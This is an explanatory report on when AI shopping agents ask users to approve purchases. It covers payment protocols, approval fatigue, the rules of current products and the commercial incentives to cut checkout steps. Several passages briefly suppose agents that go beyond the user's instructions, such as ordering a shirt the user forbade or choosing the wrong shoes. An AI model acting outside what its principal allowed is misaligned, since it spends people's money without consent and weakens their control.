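# Purchase confirmations for AI shopping agents: when an agent should ask, and whether people check what they approve

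## Where can a person be asked during an agent's purchase, and what for?

An AI shopping agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes an instruction in ordinary language, searches online shops for a matching product, fills a cart and sometimes pays. Before payment, most of these agents show the user a confirmation prompt, which asks them to approve that specific purchase. Designers have to decide when the prompt is worth the interruption, what it should show and who should control it. These decisions depend largely on whether people check what they approve.

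Agents have only recently become able to pay. Visa (2025) described four stages of development, from "AI Recommends", where a chatbot suggests products and the person buys them, through "AI Initiates" and "AI Transacts" to "AI Orchestrates". It placed most AI use at the time in the first stage. OpenAI's agents can now pay from a wallet, with a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

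People seem more willing to let an agent search for products than buy them. In a survey of 25,590 people cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that 24% of consumers would let an agent "shop and pay". The wording may explain part of the gap, since a person can let an agent pay and still expect to approve the order first. The same article covers a set of principles from six banks, which found that consumers worry about agents buying the wrong thing, spending too much or losing money to fraud.

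### One pair of running shoes, step by step

If a user in the euro area tells an agent to buy running shoes for at most 100 euros, six parties take part. The user gives the instruction and holds the card. The agent provider runs the agent. The merchant sells the shoes and collects the money, often through a payment processor. The wallet stores the card details and releases a credential that the agent can pay with. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the payment request to the issuing bank, which gave the user the card and approves or declines the charge. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification for purchases by agents, divides the work in much the same way but calls the wallet a "credential provider". It also lets one company fill several roles, so the agent provider may run the wallet too.

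The agent can ask the user questions as soon as it has the instruction, such as "Road or trail?", "Which size?" and "Do the 100 euros include delivery?" These are clarifying questions, not confirmation prompts, because no specific purchase exists yet, but a wrong guess here carries through every later step. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, proposes a more formal check at this point. The agent provider would turn the request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and the user would approve those limits before the agent starts.

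During the search, the agent can show a shortlist and let the user pick. In Merchant Advisory Group's *Agentic Commerce* (2025), the payment-technology company VGS distinguishes a shopper who sees a product in a chat and clicks "buy" from one who delegates with an instruction such as "order my usual". Clicking "buy" resembles an ordinary referral from a marketplace. When the shopper delegates, the agent chooses the product unless it comes back with options.

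Suppose the agent chooses a pair at 89 euros and the merchant adds 5.95 for delivery, for a total of 94.95. If it had chosen a pair at 97 euros, the total would have been 102.95, and the agent would have needed to know whether the limit included delivery. The finished cart is the natural place for a confirmation prompt because the merchant, product and total are all known by then. Under AP2, the merchant also signs the cart as a commitment to fulfil it.

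At checkout, the merchant can ask the buyer for information or authorisation. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) specifies the messages that shopping platforms and merchants exchange at this stage. Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a merchant can interrupt an order to get information that its software interface cannot collect, such as a choice of delivery window. It can also interrupt an otherwise complete order if its own policy or a regulation requires the buyer's authorisation. The specification's examples are a first purchase and an order over $500. The platform first fixes what it can by itself, such as a badly formatted phone number, and then sends the user to the merchant's page. The shoes would not need authorisation under a $500 rule but might under a first-purchase rule.

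UCP distinguishes between showing the buyer something and asking the buyer about it. A merchant can attach an allergen warning that the platform must display beside the item and that the buyer cannot dismiss, but the warning does not by itself stop the order. To complete the purchase, the agent must by default hand the session to a screen that runs on fixed code, where the buyer reviews the details and places the order. The exception is when both sides support AP2's signed records. Edgar, Dunn & Company's *Introduction to Agentic Commerce* predicts that checkout may shrink to a single confirmation screen, plus whatever authentication and fraud checks the merchant needs.

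The next step is payment authorisation, in which the issuing bank agrees to the charge. This is separate from the user's permission to the agent, which is also called authorisation. Under AP2, the bank, the wallet or the merchant can each challenge the transaction, and the user answers on a trusted surface, a screen that shows and collects an approval and that the agent cannot alter. One common method is 3-D Secure, the card industry's protocol for checking that an online payer is the cardholder. According to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the protocol's "frictionless" route lets the issuing bank judge the risk from up to 150 pieces of data, such as device and location, without asking the cardholder anything. The same analysis finds that this route fails when an agent pays through a programming interface or a browser without a screen, which would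 push more agent purchases towards an explicit question.

Edgar, Dunn & Company add that cardholders in Europe typically have to authenticate actively anyway. Strong customer authentication rules require the payer to be verified with two independent factors. The shoe buyer may therefore have to respond twice, once to the agent's prompt and once to the bank's, unless the agent provider and the bank combine their checks.

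Approving the payment does not finish the purchase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's warning that an approved payment does not necessarily mean a placed order, so customers should look for the retailer's confirmation. UCP requires the merchant to send a confirmation email and treats a completed checkout as unchangeable. If the shoes turn out to be wrong, the user has to cancel the order or return them, and the agent may need to ask whether to file a claim or accept a replacement.

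### Present, absent, and permission in advance

Under AP2, a user who is present sees the finished cart and approves it, while a user who will be absent approves a set of conditions in advance. AP2 gives the example of telling an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat back what it understands the task to be, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or a similar check. The signed digital record of what the user authorised is called a mandate.

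Under AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant or the wallet can bring an absent user back to approve the actual cart by returning an error. AP2 provides for this when the merchant is unsure it can meet the user's needs, for example because a request such as "running shoes for at most 100 euros" names no specific product.

With pre-approval, the user gives permission in advance for purchases within stated limits, and the agent does not ask about each one. An approval threshold is a limit, usually an amount, above which the agent must ask before buying. The agent would ask about the shoes if the threshold were 50 euros, but not if it were 150. A pre-approval for running shoes up to 100 euros would also cover the order, but it would not cover a 40-euro toaster.

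*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) contains an example of such permissions in a simulated ten-day purchase of a computer monitor. Three users differ in what they let the agent do. The "Reviewer" wants to approve both the order and the saving of a plan to a connected collection. The "Planner" lets the agent save the plan but wants to approve the order. The "Operator" lets the agent save the plan and make the specified £160 purchase. All three require a separate approval before the agent claims a replacement or a price adjustment after the purchase. OpenAI expects to offer pre-approval in its wallet later, with limits on spending, category or time, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*.

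### Four jobs, one tap

A confirmation can catch a wrong purchase before payment, prove who is paying, record consent, and determine who bears any loss. A single approval often has to serve all four purposes. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes a wallet in which the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised.

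Now suppose the agent mistakenly picks a trail shoe in size 40 for a user who runs on pavement and wears size 41. The prompt lists the merchant, the shoe's model name and size, the total of 94.95 euros and the card. The user sees that the total is under 100 euros and approves the purchase with a fingerprint, without noticing the mistake.

The tap proves who is paying about as well as it would have for the right shoes, because the sensor compares a finger with a stored print whether or not the user read the screen. The record of consent is also in order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes verified mandates and receipts as usable evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That evidence covers what was on the screen, including the wrong size, but no party's record shows that the user looked only at the price.

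Tapping to approve a purchase mostly makes it harder for the user to recover a loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US practice limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised card transactions, typically to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards. The issuing bank generally reimburses the customer first. It can then pass the loss to the merchant's bank, and so to the merchant, through a chargeback, unless the merchant has sufficient evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment and that it was properly authenticated. A fingerprint and a record of the cart are evidence of this. Dunham's *Banks want AI to manage your money* says the distinction between authorised and unauthorised transactions is also central to when British banks must reimburse customers. The shoe buyer can still try to return the shoes, and card protections for defective goods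 remain, but a claim that the payment was unauthorised looks weak.

Confirmations have failed only at the first job, catching a wrong order, which is also the only one that required the user to read anything. A bank can sometimes establish who is paying from background data, and a system can record consent to limits before the search begins. But to catch the trail shoe in size 40, someone has to compare the order with what the user wanted, some of which the user may never have stated.

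Deciding who bears the loss is harder when no one tapped to approve the purchase. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* describes a hypothetical consumer who asks an assistant to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. Whether the consumer authorised that charge depends on what the instruction allowed, and each company involved may have only part of the information needed to tell. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. In Luitel's example, a user asks for a shirt under $30 and forbids the agent to buy it, but the agent orders it anyway. The retailer's record of the order, the provider's record of the instruction and the payment service's record of the charge can all be accurate, yet nothing connects the charge to the task.

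People in the industry do not agree on who should pay in such cases. Nirav Kamdar, chief technology officer of Amazon Pay, suggested as a rule of thumb that the customer could be responsible after failing to specify safeguards, and that the regulated company behind the agent could be responsible if the agent went outside clear instructions (Lukka, 2026, in *BFSI Summit*). This rule does not help much with the shoes, since trail shoes in the wrong size are still running shoes under 100 euros. The Merchant Advisory Group writes in its paper that consumers "remain accountable for agent mistakes" unless regulation dictates otherwise. AP2 supplies evidence but, as Luitel points out, does not decide who bears the loss.

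### Attention over many purchases

A single careless approval is an accident, but an agent that shops every week asks for approval many times, mostly for orders with nothing wrong.

Habituation is the decline in attention to something a person sees repeatedly. If a confirmation screen has the same layout and button every time, the user may stop noticing its details without meaning to.

Approval fatigue means approving without checking because prompts are frequent and rarely matter. It can involve a choice, even a sensible one, since after thirty correct carts a user may conclude that reading the next one is a waste of time. A new screen design might counter habituation without changing that conclusion.

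The catch rate is the probability that a user who is asked about a wrong purchase notices and refuses it. If an agent gets 4 orders in 100 wrong and the catch rate is one in four, asking before every order takes 100 prompts to stop one wrong purchase, and the other three go through. If the catch rate is near zero, the prompts still authenticate the payer and record consent, but they stop almost no wrong purchases.

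Whether to ask therefore depends first on how high the catch rate is in practice and how fast it falls as prompts accumulate. There is evidence on both from security warnings, consent dialogs, hospital alerts and the approval requests of coding agents. If attention is scarce, the next question is above what price, and at what other signs of trouble, an agent should stop. A prompt is also useful only if the cart on the screen matches the order that reaches the merchant, so it matters who controls that screen and how its design could get people to look. The law requires some stops whatever users prefer, while sellers and platforms have commercial reasons to want fewer. We begin with what today's agents do at the moment of payment.

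## When do today's shopping agents stop for approval?

As of December 2026, the shopping agents from OpenAI and Meta ask for approval before every purchase. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets an agent place an order only after the buyer has authorised it. Google's shopping features also ask first. Amazon is the main exception, because its shopping assistant can buy a product without asking again once the price falls to a level the customer has set.

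The dates in the table are launch dates, and the Google and Amazon rows give the rules at launch.

| System | When the user must approve | What the user reviews | How the user approves | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Wallet (US, November 2026) | Before every purchase | Merchant, items, total and card, plus any shipping or recurring-payment terms | Face ID, fingerprint or a similar check | Substitute card number from the card network |
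| Muse with Link (US, September 2026; UK, November 2026) | Before every purchase | The proposed order | Approval in Muse | Single-use card |
| Shopify checkout tools (2026) | Before the agent submits the order | Varies with the agent and checkout | Buyer authorisation | Shop Pay or another checkout method |
| Google "buy for me" (US, November 2025) | After the price falls within the user's budget | Purchase and delivery details | Confirmation on Google's screen | Google Pay |
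| Amazon Buy for Me (US, April 2025) | Before every purchase from another brand's site | Address, taxes, delivery fees and payment method | Order button on Amazon's checkout page | Payment details held by Amazon |
| Amazon auto-buy (US, November 2025) | Once, when setting the target price | Product and target price | Instruction in advance | Default payment method |

### The same prompt for batteries and laptops

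OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, must get approval before each payment they make through ChatGPT Wallet, though the user adds a card only once. OpenAI promotes the product as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check for every purchase. At launch it works only in conversations with dots, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*. OpenAI's own description also names ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding agent, so the company presumably plans to extend the wallet to them.

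Meta applies the same rule to Muse, its personal agent. Shoppers must approve every order individually, even after linking a shop and storing payment details, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), which relays Meta's announcement. A shopper can ask Muse to look for a gift, close the app and leave the search running for days, but Muse needs approval before it buys anything.

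Neither company sets a price below which its agent can buy without approval, so a 4-euro pack of batteries leads to the same request as a 900-euro laptop. Someone who buys three things a week through one of these agents would answer about 156 requests a year. If 4 orders in 100 were wrong, the rate assumed earlier, about six of those requests would be for a wrong order.

The Paypers reports that Muse also asks for approval before actions other than purchases, such as sending a message, and Meta treats reading email and sending it as separate permissions. A Muse user may therefore approve many things in a week that don't involve money. If the requests look alike, users who get used to approving one kind without checking could do the same with the others.

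Shopify puts the approval rule on the seller's side. Its new tools use WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website offer functions for an agent in the user's browser to call directly. Agents could already search a Shopify store and build a cart. The Paypers describes three additions: get_checkout reads the checkout, update_checkout changes details such as the address or delivery option, and complete_checkout places the order once the buyer has authorised it.

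Only the last step depends on the buyer's authorisation, so the order of the calls matters. The running shoes cost 89 euros, plus 5.95 for delivery. If the agent switched to express delivery at 12 euros, the total would rise from 94.95 to 101 euros and exceed the user's limit. The user can catch this only if they approve the purchase after the agent's last change.

In November 2025 Google launched a feature that can buy a product for shoppers who are tracking its price. The shopper picks a size, a colour and an amount to spend, and Google notifies them when the price falls within that budget. If the shopper wants to go ahead, Google asks them to confirm the purchase and delivery details, then buys from the merchant's site with Google Pay. Google's browser agent in Chrome, launched in January 2026, also pauses for confirmation before a purchase.

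Amazon's Buy for Me, which the company began testing in April 2025, lets customers order products that Amazon doesn't sell itself. The customer finds the product in Amazon's app and confirms the order on an Amazon checkout page. An agent then completes the purchase on the brand's own site. The confirmation step looks much like an ordinary Amazon order, which may help customers understand it but also gives them little reason to look more closely than usual.

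### What is on the approval screen

According to OpenAI's *release notes* (2026), a ChatGPT Wallet user reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card before paying. Asianet Newsable reports that the review also includes shipping and recurring-payment terms when available. A user can catch the trail shoe in size 40 if the item line gives the model and size and they read it.

The list leaves out the user's original request. Someone who asked for road shoes in size 41 must remember that and compare it with the screen. This is easy a minute after giving the instruction but harder after Muse has spent four days searching for a gift. Showing the request beside the cart would save the user from having to remember it, although it couldn't help with preferences the user never stated.

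The confirmation may also omit the delivery address. OpenAI's list doesn't name it, although the shipping terms might include it. Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* explains that the dot passes the shipping address and contact details to the merchant. If the user isn't shown the address, an agent that picked an old one could send the order to the wrong house even when the user had carefully checked everything on the screen.

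Even when an agent asks the user to approve each purchase, one approval of a recurring payment can cover a series of later charges. A user who approves a coffee subscription at 15 euros a month sees one screen, but the seller may collect 180 euros over the year. Showing the terms gives the user a chance to notice this, but the single approval is still close to pre-approval.

GeekRadar recommends that Muse users check the item, the seller and the promised arrival date when the agent brings back the order, because changing it then only requires editing the basket. Users can also check earlier by opening a view of the browser session, and they can take over from the agent or stop the task. An activity log records the agent's actions and permissions. These controls are useful to someone who suspects a problem, but a person who delegated the search to save time is unlikely to watch it.

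The two systems also differ in how the user approves an order. OpenAI requires Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, so another person holding the unlocked phone can't easily approve a purchase. Accounts of Muse describe the agent returning to the user for approval but don't say that a biometric check is required. A plain tap would be weaker evidence of who approved the order, but the difference probably matters little for catching mistakes.

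### What the approval releases

In ChatGPT Wallet, the card network issues the substitute card number, or payment token, only after the user approves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). An agent that skipped the prompt would have no token to pay with, so this stop is harder to bypass than an instruction telling the model to ask first.

Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payment company Stripe. Link generates a one-time card for each transaction, and in the UK one of its payment routes uses a virtual card limited to the approved purchase. On sites that support Shop Pay, Shopify's wallet, Muse can also use the payment and delivery details the shopper has saved in Shop Pay.

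A limit on the card can stop an agent from spending more than the user approved or from using the card again, but it normally can't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing. The bank usually receives the merchant's name and the amount, but not product details such as shoe size.

Saved accounts are harder to protect in this way. When Muse launched in the US, Meta planned to support the password manager 1Password so that the agent could use a person's existing logins. An agent signed in to a shop that already has a card on file might be able to order without requesting a payment credential from a wallet. In that case, lacking a credential would not stop the agent from breaking Meta's rule that every purchase needs approval. Muse has a separate control process that oversees the agent's outgoing actions and could enforce the rule.

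Visa and Mastercard supply credentials for agents built by other companies, so they don't usually show the approval prompt themselves. Both announced programmes in April 2025. Visa Intelligent Commerce replaces card details with tokens that confirm a chosen agent may act for the cardholder, and Visa said consumers would set spending limits and conditions. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses Agentic Tokens and requires agents to register and pass verification before they can pay. A network can therefore refuse an unknown agent or a charge outside the limits, but the agent's provider decides how often to ask for approval.

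American Express has taken a similar position. The Paypers reports that the company's first integration for agents is ChatGPT Wallet, and that Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, described cardholders reviewing and approving each purchase.

The payment method also affects what happens when a user approves a mistake. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, such as a claim over a defective item. Link's protections for Muse go further, with free returns on eligible purchases, cover for lost or damaged goods, and adjustments when a price drops. A free return would help a buyer who approved shoes in the wrong size more than a dispute would, because the shoes aren't defective. When returns are free and easy, a missed mistake costs the buyer less, so there is less reason to interrupt every small purchase.

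### An approved payment is not yet an order

OpenAI warns that "approval alone doesn't confirm an order". A purchase can still fail after the user approves it with a fingerprint. The issuing bank can refuse the charge. The merchant's fraud system can wrongly flag a legitimate agent, then decline the payment or cancel the order after accepting it. Help Net Security notes that the wallet's tokens work with existing checkouts, but the risk systems in front of them may still reject the purchase.

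Some sites block agents before they can ask for approval. OpenAI warns that websites may do this by accident, but some do it on purpose. Constantin reports that United Airlines will block agents from booking tickets, and The Paypers cites a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that Amazon had blocked Muse from its retail site. To reduce accidental blocks, OpenAI advises merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method bots use to sign their requests so that sites can verify where they come from.

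After approving a purchase, the user may wrongly think the task is finished. Someone who approves a birthday present on Monday and never looks for the merchant's email may learn on Friday that the shop cancelled the order. A failed order also leads to more prompts. If the agent tries a second shop, the merchant and probably the total will differ, so an agent that needs approval for every purchase has to ask again. By then the user has already decided to buy the item and may approve the new order without checking the details.

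A useful system would report each step separately, for example "you approved 94.95 euros", "the bank accepted the charge" and "the shop confirmed the order". The agent could then return to the user only if a later step failed.

### Who has announced pre-approval, and who offers it

OpenAI has announced pre-approval of purchases by amount, category or period but doesn't offer it yet. It expects to do so "eventually", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters report. The Paypers reports that the company plans extra safeguards based on biometric checks and records of what users have authorised.

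The wording doesn't specify whether such limits would apply per order or per month. A limit of 100 euros per order would allow five pairs of shoes at 89 euros each in one month, or 445 euros in total. A limit of 100 euros per month would stop the agent after the first pair. A limit per order protects against a single expensive mistake and a monthly limit against many small ones, but a user who sets one may believe they have set the other.

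Asianet Newsable reports that users can't add virtual cards to ChatGPT Wallet at launch, so they can't use one to cap their spending. Some banks and card services let customers set a spending cap on a virtual card, which would apply even if the wallet had no limits of its own.

Meta lets people delegate an open-ended search but still asks them to approve the purchase. Similarly, Google's price tracking contacts shoppers when the price fits their budget, and they decide whether to buy. Google has more recently connected its Wallet to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, but paying there still takes a separate step, according to GeekRadar.

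Google comes closer to pre-approval with Duplex, its system for phoning businesses on a user's behalf. GeekRadar describes a call in which the user approves a brief beforehand, and the system can then accept a restaurant's counteroffer, such as a later table. Stopping to ask the user is awkward while someone at the restaurant waits on the line. A request for a deposit is a harder case, because it involves the user's money as well as the time of the booking.

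Amazon lets customers approve purchases in advance in a narrow case. With the auto-buy feature it announced for its Rufus assistant in November 2025, a customer names a product and a target price. When the price falls far enough, Amazon places the order using the customer's default payment method and address, sends a notification and gives the customer a short time to cancel. The customer has already picked the exact product, so the agent can't choose the wrong one. The remaining risks are that the customer no longer wants the item, has bought it elsewhere or has moved house.

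That notification lets the customer check the order only after it is placed. If the customer does nothing, the purchase goes ahead, whereas ignoring a confirmation prompt prevents it. Amazon can do this partly because it controls the shop, the payment and the cancellation. OpenAI's agent buys from merchants that set their own return and cancellation rules, so it can't promise the same terms for every order.

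## Why do platforms and sellers want fewer confirmation steps?

The companies behind shopping agents mostly earn money when purchases go through, and each extra screen gives a shopper another chance to leave. Online shops had this problem long before agents. Lee (2023), in *One-click checkout increases spending and engagement, shows study*, cites an estimate that 70% of shoppers leave before paying, partly because they find checkout too complicated. Amazon addressed this by letting customers complete most of the checkout in advance.

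### What 1-Click removed

Amazon applied for a patent on one-click ordering in 1997 and received it in September 1999. *While Amazon Says Goodbye, the Rest of the Industry Says Hello* (Hussin, 2017) quotes an example of the patent's claims, in which the shop receives a request for an item, uses an identifier to look up the customer's stored details, and generates and fulfils the order without a shopping cart. Customers entered their card number and address only once.

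In an ordinary checkout, the customer reviews the cart, address and card before each order. With 1-Click, the customer agreed to the address and card in advance, at registration, and later chose and bought a product with one click. They still consented to each product at the time of the order, because they were looking at it when they clicked.

When an agent picks the product, however, the user may be seeing it for the first time when they tap to approve the cart. That tap has to cover the model, size, seller and price as well as the payment. It takes as little effort as a 1-Click order, but the user has much more to check.

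Amazon sued the bookseller Barnes & Noble 23 days after its one-click patent was granted, according to Stanford's *Amazon One-Click Shopping*. It won an injunction that forced Barnes & Noble to add steps to its checkout (TeleRead, *Amazon's one-click patent expires next month*, 2017). Apple paid for a licence in 2000. After the patent expired in September 2017, other American shops could offer the feature freely.

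### What one-click buying did to spending

Until 2021, only Amazon knew what 1-Click was worth. *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (Unal and Park, 2021) then studied an Asian retailer of clothes, shoes and other goods that introduced the same feature in January 2017. The data covered 977 customers who signed up voluntarily and 17,229 who did not.

The customers who signed up already spent $14.98 a month on average, against $6.21 for the others, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Unal and Park used past purchases, browsing, age and other data to estimate how likely each customer was to sign up, and matched 801 who did with similar customers who didn't. They then compared how each group's spending changed between the year before and the year after.

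Adopters increased their spending by 17.4% relative to the matched customers over 12 months. The effect was 29.7% in the first three months, so part of it was novelty. For a customer who had spent $15 a month, 17.4% is about $2.60 more a month. This conversion is rough because Unal and Park added one to each month's spending, to handle months without purchases, and then took the logarithm.

The journal version, *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (2023), uses 35 months of data and reaches the same conclusion. Lee's summary of it reports a larger effect, with spending up 28.5% over 15 months and purchases 43% more frequent. Because the two versions' estimates differ, the size of the effect is uncertain.

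The main doubt is whether the button caused the increase. Someone who has just had a baby may sign up for faster ordering because they expect to buy more, and matching customers on past behaviour doesn't account for that. Unal and Park tried to address such hidden differences by comparing early adopters with customers who signed up later, and found a similar three-month effect of 28.4%. Excluding the month of sign-up also hardly changed the yearly figure. These checks make a large error less likely, but customers' plans when they signed up could still explain some of the rise. The study also covers only one company, and Lee reports that Park and Unal call for replication elsewhere.

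Customers who bought the same things repeatedly increased their spending more than those who liked to try new products. People would most naturally pre-approve repeat orders, so an agent provider might expect the largest gains from them.

The result doesn't carry over directly to a confirmation prompt, though. One-click buying spared customers from filling a cart and checking out, but an agent has already done that work before it asks. Removing the prompt saves the user a few seconds if they are present. The saving is larger if they are away, because an unanswered prompt can delay the order until the price changes or the item sells out.

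### ChatGPT's first checkout

Before building a wallet for agents, OpenAI tried to reduce the steps between asking about a product and buying it. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) announced Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, first for American users buying from Etsy sellers, with over a million Shopify merchants to follow. Users tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details without leaving the chat. Each purchase could contain only one item.

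Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each completed purchase. For Shopify merchants it was 4%, on top of Shopify's own charges, while Google's and Microsoft's rival channels were free at the time, according to Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026). On a $100 pair of shoes, OpenAI earned $4 if the user completed the order and nothing if the user backed out at the last screen, so it had a direct interest in users getting through the final confirmation, even though its launch rules kept that step.

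OpenAI said the fee did not influence its product results. But when several merchants sold the same product, OpenAI ranked them by factors that included price, quality, availability and whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

ChatGPT's Instant Checkout attracted few merchants and few buyers. In early March 2026, Shopify's president said that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026).

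Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through the feature from November 2025. Walmart executive Daniel Danker said these products converted at a third of the rate of those that required a click through to Walmart's own site. The two groups contained different products, so the checkout may not explain the whole gap. Danker's explanation was that customers feared receiving five boxes when they wanted one, and didn't want to buy a single item separately while others sat in their Walmart cart.

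OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026) announced that merchants would use their own checkouts because Instant Checkout had not offered enough flexibility. Shopify purchases moved to the merchants' stores, which open in a browser inside the app or in a separate tab.

Shoppers in this case bought more often when they left the chat to check out. Leaving took at least one more step, but it led to a cart that could hold several items and to their existing loyalty points and saved account. Walmart's site also asked buyers to confirm, so the confirmation probably wasn't why fewer people bought in the chat. Removing a step seems to help sales when the step only adds work, such as typing an address, but can hurt them when shoppers use the step to combine or compare orders.

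### Ten million accounts and a 38-fold rise

Agents that pay have attracted more interest since then, but the public figures come from the companies that sell them. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's Muse (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). That figure would include people who connected a calendar but never bought anything.

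Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reports that about 25% of those who set up Muse use it daily, or roughly 2.5 million people. Its shopping figure is ambiguous. It could mean that more than a quarter of active users shop through Muse and spend over $200 per purchase on average, or that more than a quarter of those who shop spend that much. If "active" means daily, the first reading implies at least 625,000 shoppers. Under the second, the number of shoppers is unknown.

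Stripe said on 29 September 2026 that purchases by agents through its Link wallet had grown 38-fold in a month. It did not disclose the number of purchases or their value, according to Exame (2026), so the total could still be small. Muse began to use Link around that time, which may account for much of the growth.

Even so, these purchases grew while Link required approval for each one, so the prompt didn't deter everyone. Stripe still lists budgets without individual approval as a future feature. When it introduces them, the share of users who turn the prompt off will be a better measure of demand for fewer confirmations than the current growth rate.

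Meta has a strong reason to want people to complete their orders, because it plans to keep Muse free for most users and take a percentage of their purchases. Zuckerberg expects Muse to eventually earn more than Meta's other apps, which bring in several hundred dollars per user each year. At the 4% fee that OpenAI charged, earning $300 a year from one user would take $7,500 of purchases, or about 38 orders of $200 each. Subscriptions from heavy users would lower that number, but Meta will still notice if people abandon one order in ten at the approval screen.

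### Who gains from each missing step

"Fewer steps" can mean several different changes, and each one moves money and risk differently.

| Step removed | Who gains most | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Typing the card number and address | The buyer saves time, and the merchant loses fewer unfinished orders | The buyer, if the order goes to an old address |
| Visiting the merchant's own cart | The agent provider keeps the shopper in its app | The merchant loses chances to sell more, and the buyer may pay for separate deliveries |
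| Approving the finished order | The agent provider, merchant and card network, through orders that would have stalled | The buyer first, then the merchant through returns and the issuing bank through disputes |
| The bank's check on the payer | The merchant, through fewer failed payments | The bank or the merchant, depending on who must absorb the fraud |

A card network earns fees on the payments it carries, so it benefits from more purchases whether or not they suit the buyer. Over time, though, it could lose payments, because cardholders who lose money through agents may stop shopping that way. An issuing bank also earns from card payments, but it is usually the first to pay when a customer disputes one.

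The merchant has the most conflicted incentives, because it gains from extra sales but pays for returns. Suppose a shop sells the trail shoes for 89 euros, expects to keep 15 euros of that after its costs, and pays 12 euros to ship and restock a returned pair. One return uses up most of the profit on a good sale. If 4 orders in 100 were wrong and all came back, the shop would lose 48 euros in return costs and 60 euros in margin, or 108 euros out of a possible 1,500. Removing the prompt would still be profitable if it brought in at least eight extra good orders.

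If a customer disputes a purchase and the merchant has no record of approval, the merchant may lose the goods, the money and a dispute fee. Merchants that sell expensive or easily resold goods therefore have a reason to keep the confirmation, even if it reduces sales somewhat.

The agent provider normally bears less of these losses because the merchant handles returns, but this can change if the provider or its payment partner takes on some of the risk. Under Link's purchase protection, Stripe loses money when a wrong order leads to a covered return, so it has a reason to care about accuracy as well as volume.

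### Who wants to keep a stop, and where

Surveys suggest that most people want to make the final decision on a purchase themselves. In the large survey described earlier, only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. A Global Payments survey cited by Exame found that 41% of Brazilians require confirmation before an AI buys something. Some of the other 59% may refuse to let an AI buy at all, rather than accept purchases without confirmation. Most respondents in these surveys have never bought anything through an agent, and people who have had twenty correct deliveries may answer differently.

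Retailers resist for other reasons. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana told Modern Retail that a shop wants to show customers its other products, and that a retailer that can't do so becomes a "commodity-based business". Expedia, Instacart and Lowe's also told Modern Retail that they use ChatGPT to reach customers but complete the sale on their own sites. Instacart's reasons included substitutions and dietary preferences, which are hard to settle in a single approval.

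The same motive may help explain why some companies block agents entirely, as Amazon reportedly did with Muse and United Airlines plans to do. Amazon offers auto-buy itself, so it evidently accepts fewer steps but prefers to remove them inside its own shop.

A retailer that insists on its own checkout protects shoppers only by accident. The buyer has to look at the cart again and may notice a wrong size, but the retailer can also fill the checkout with offers, which the buyer may read instead of the order.

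### More orders or better ones?

Sellers often treat a higher conversion rate as proof that customers like a shorter checkout. The one-click study offers some support. Unal and Park found that the number of returned products rose by only 1.4% and the share of products returned by 0.8%. Returns should have risen sharply if the button had mainly caused purchases that people regretted. They concluded that the evidence for impulse buying was limited. Customers also visited the site more often, bought from more categories, and used the ordinary checkout for about half of their later orders, so the button alone doesn't explain their later purchases.

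However, returns are a weak measure of regret. People keep things they wish they hadn't bought, especially cheap ones, because sending them back takes effort. Unal and Park also cite an earlier experiment by Dutta and colleagues in which people who paid in one step remembered their spending less well than those who paid in several. Shoppers who lose track of their spending have less reason to return anything.

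The published study also raises the possibility that the extra purchases came from competing shops. If so, the retailer's customers might have spent little or no more overall, despite its 28.5% gain. They would have saved some time, and perhaps paid higher prices because they compared fewer shops, while the seller counted the whole increase as growth.

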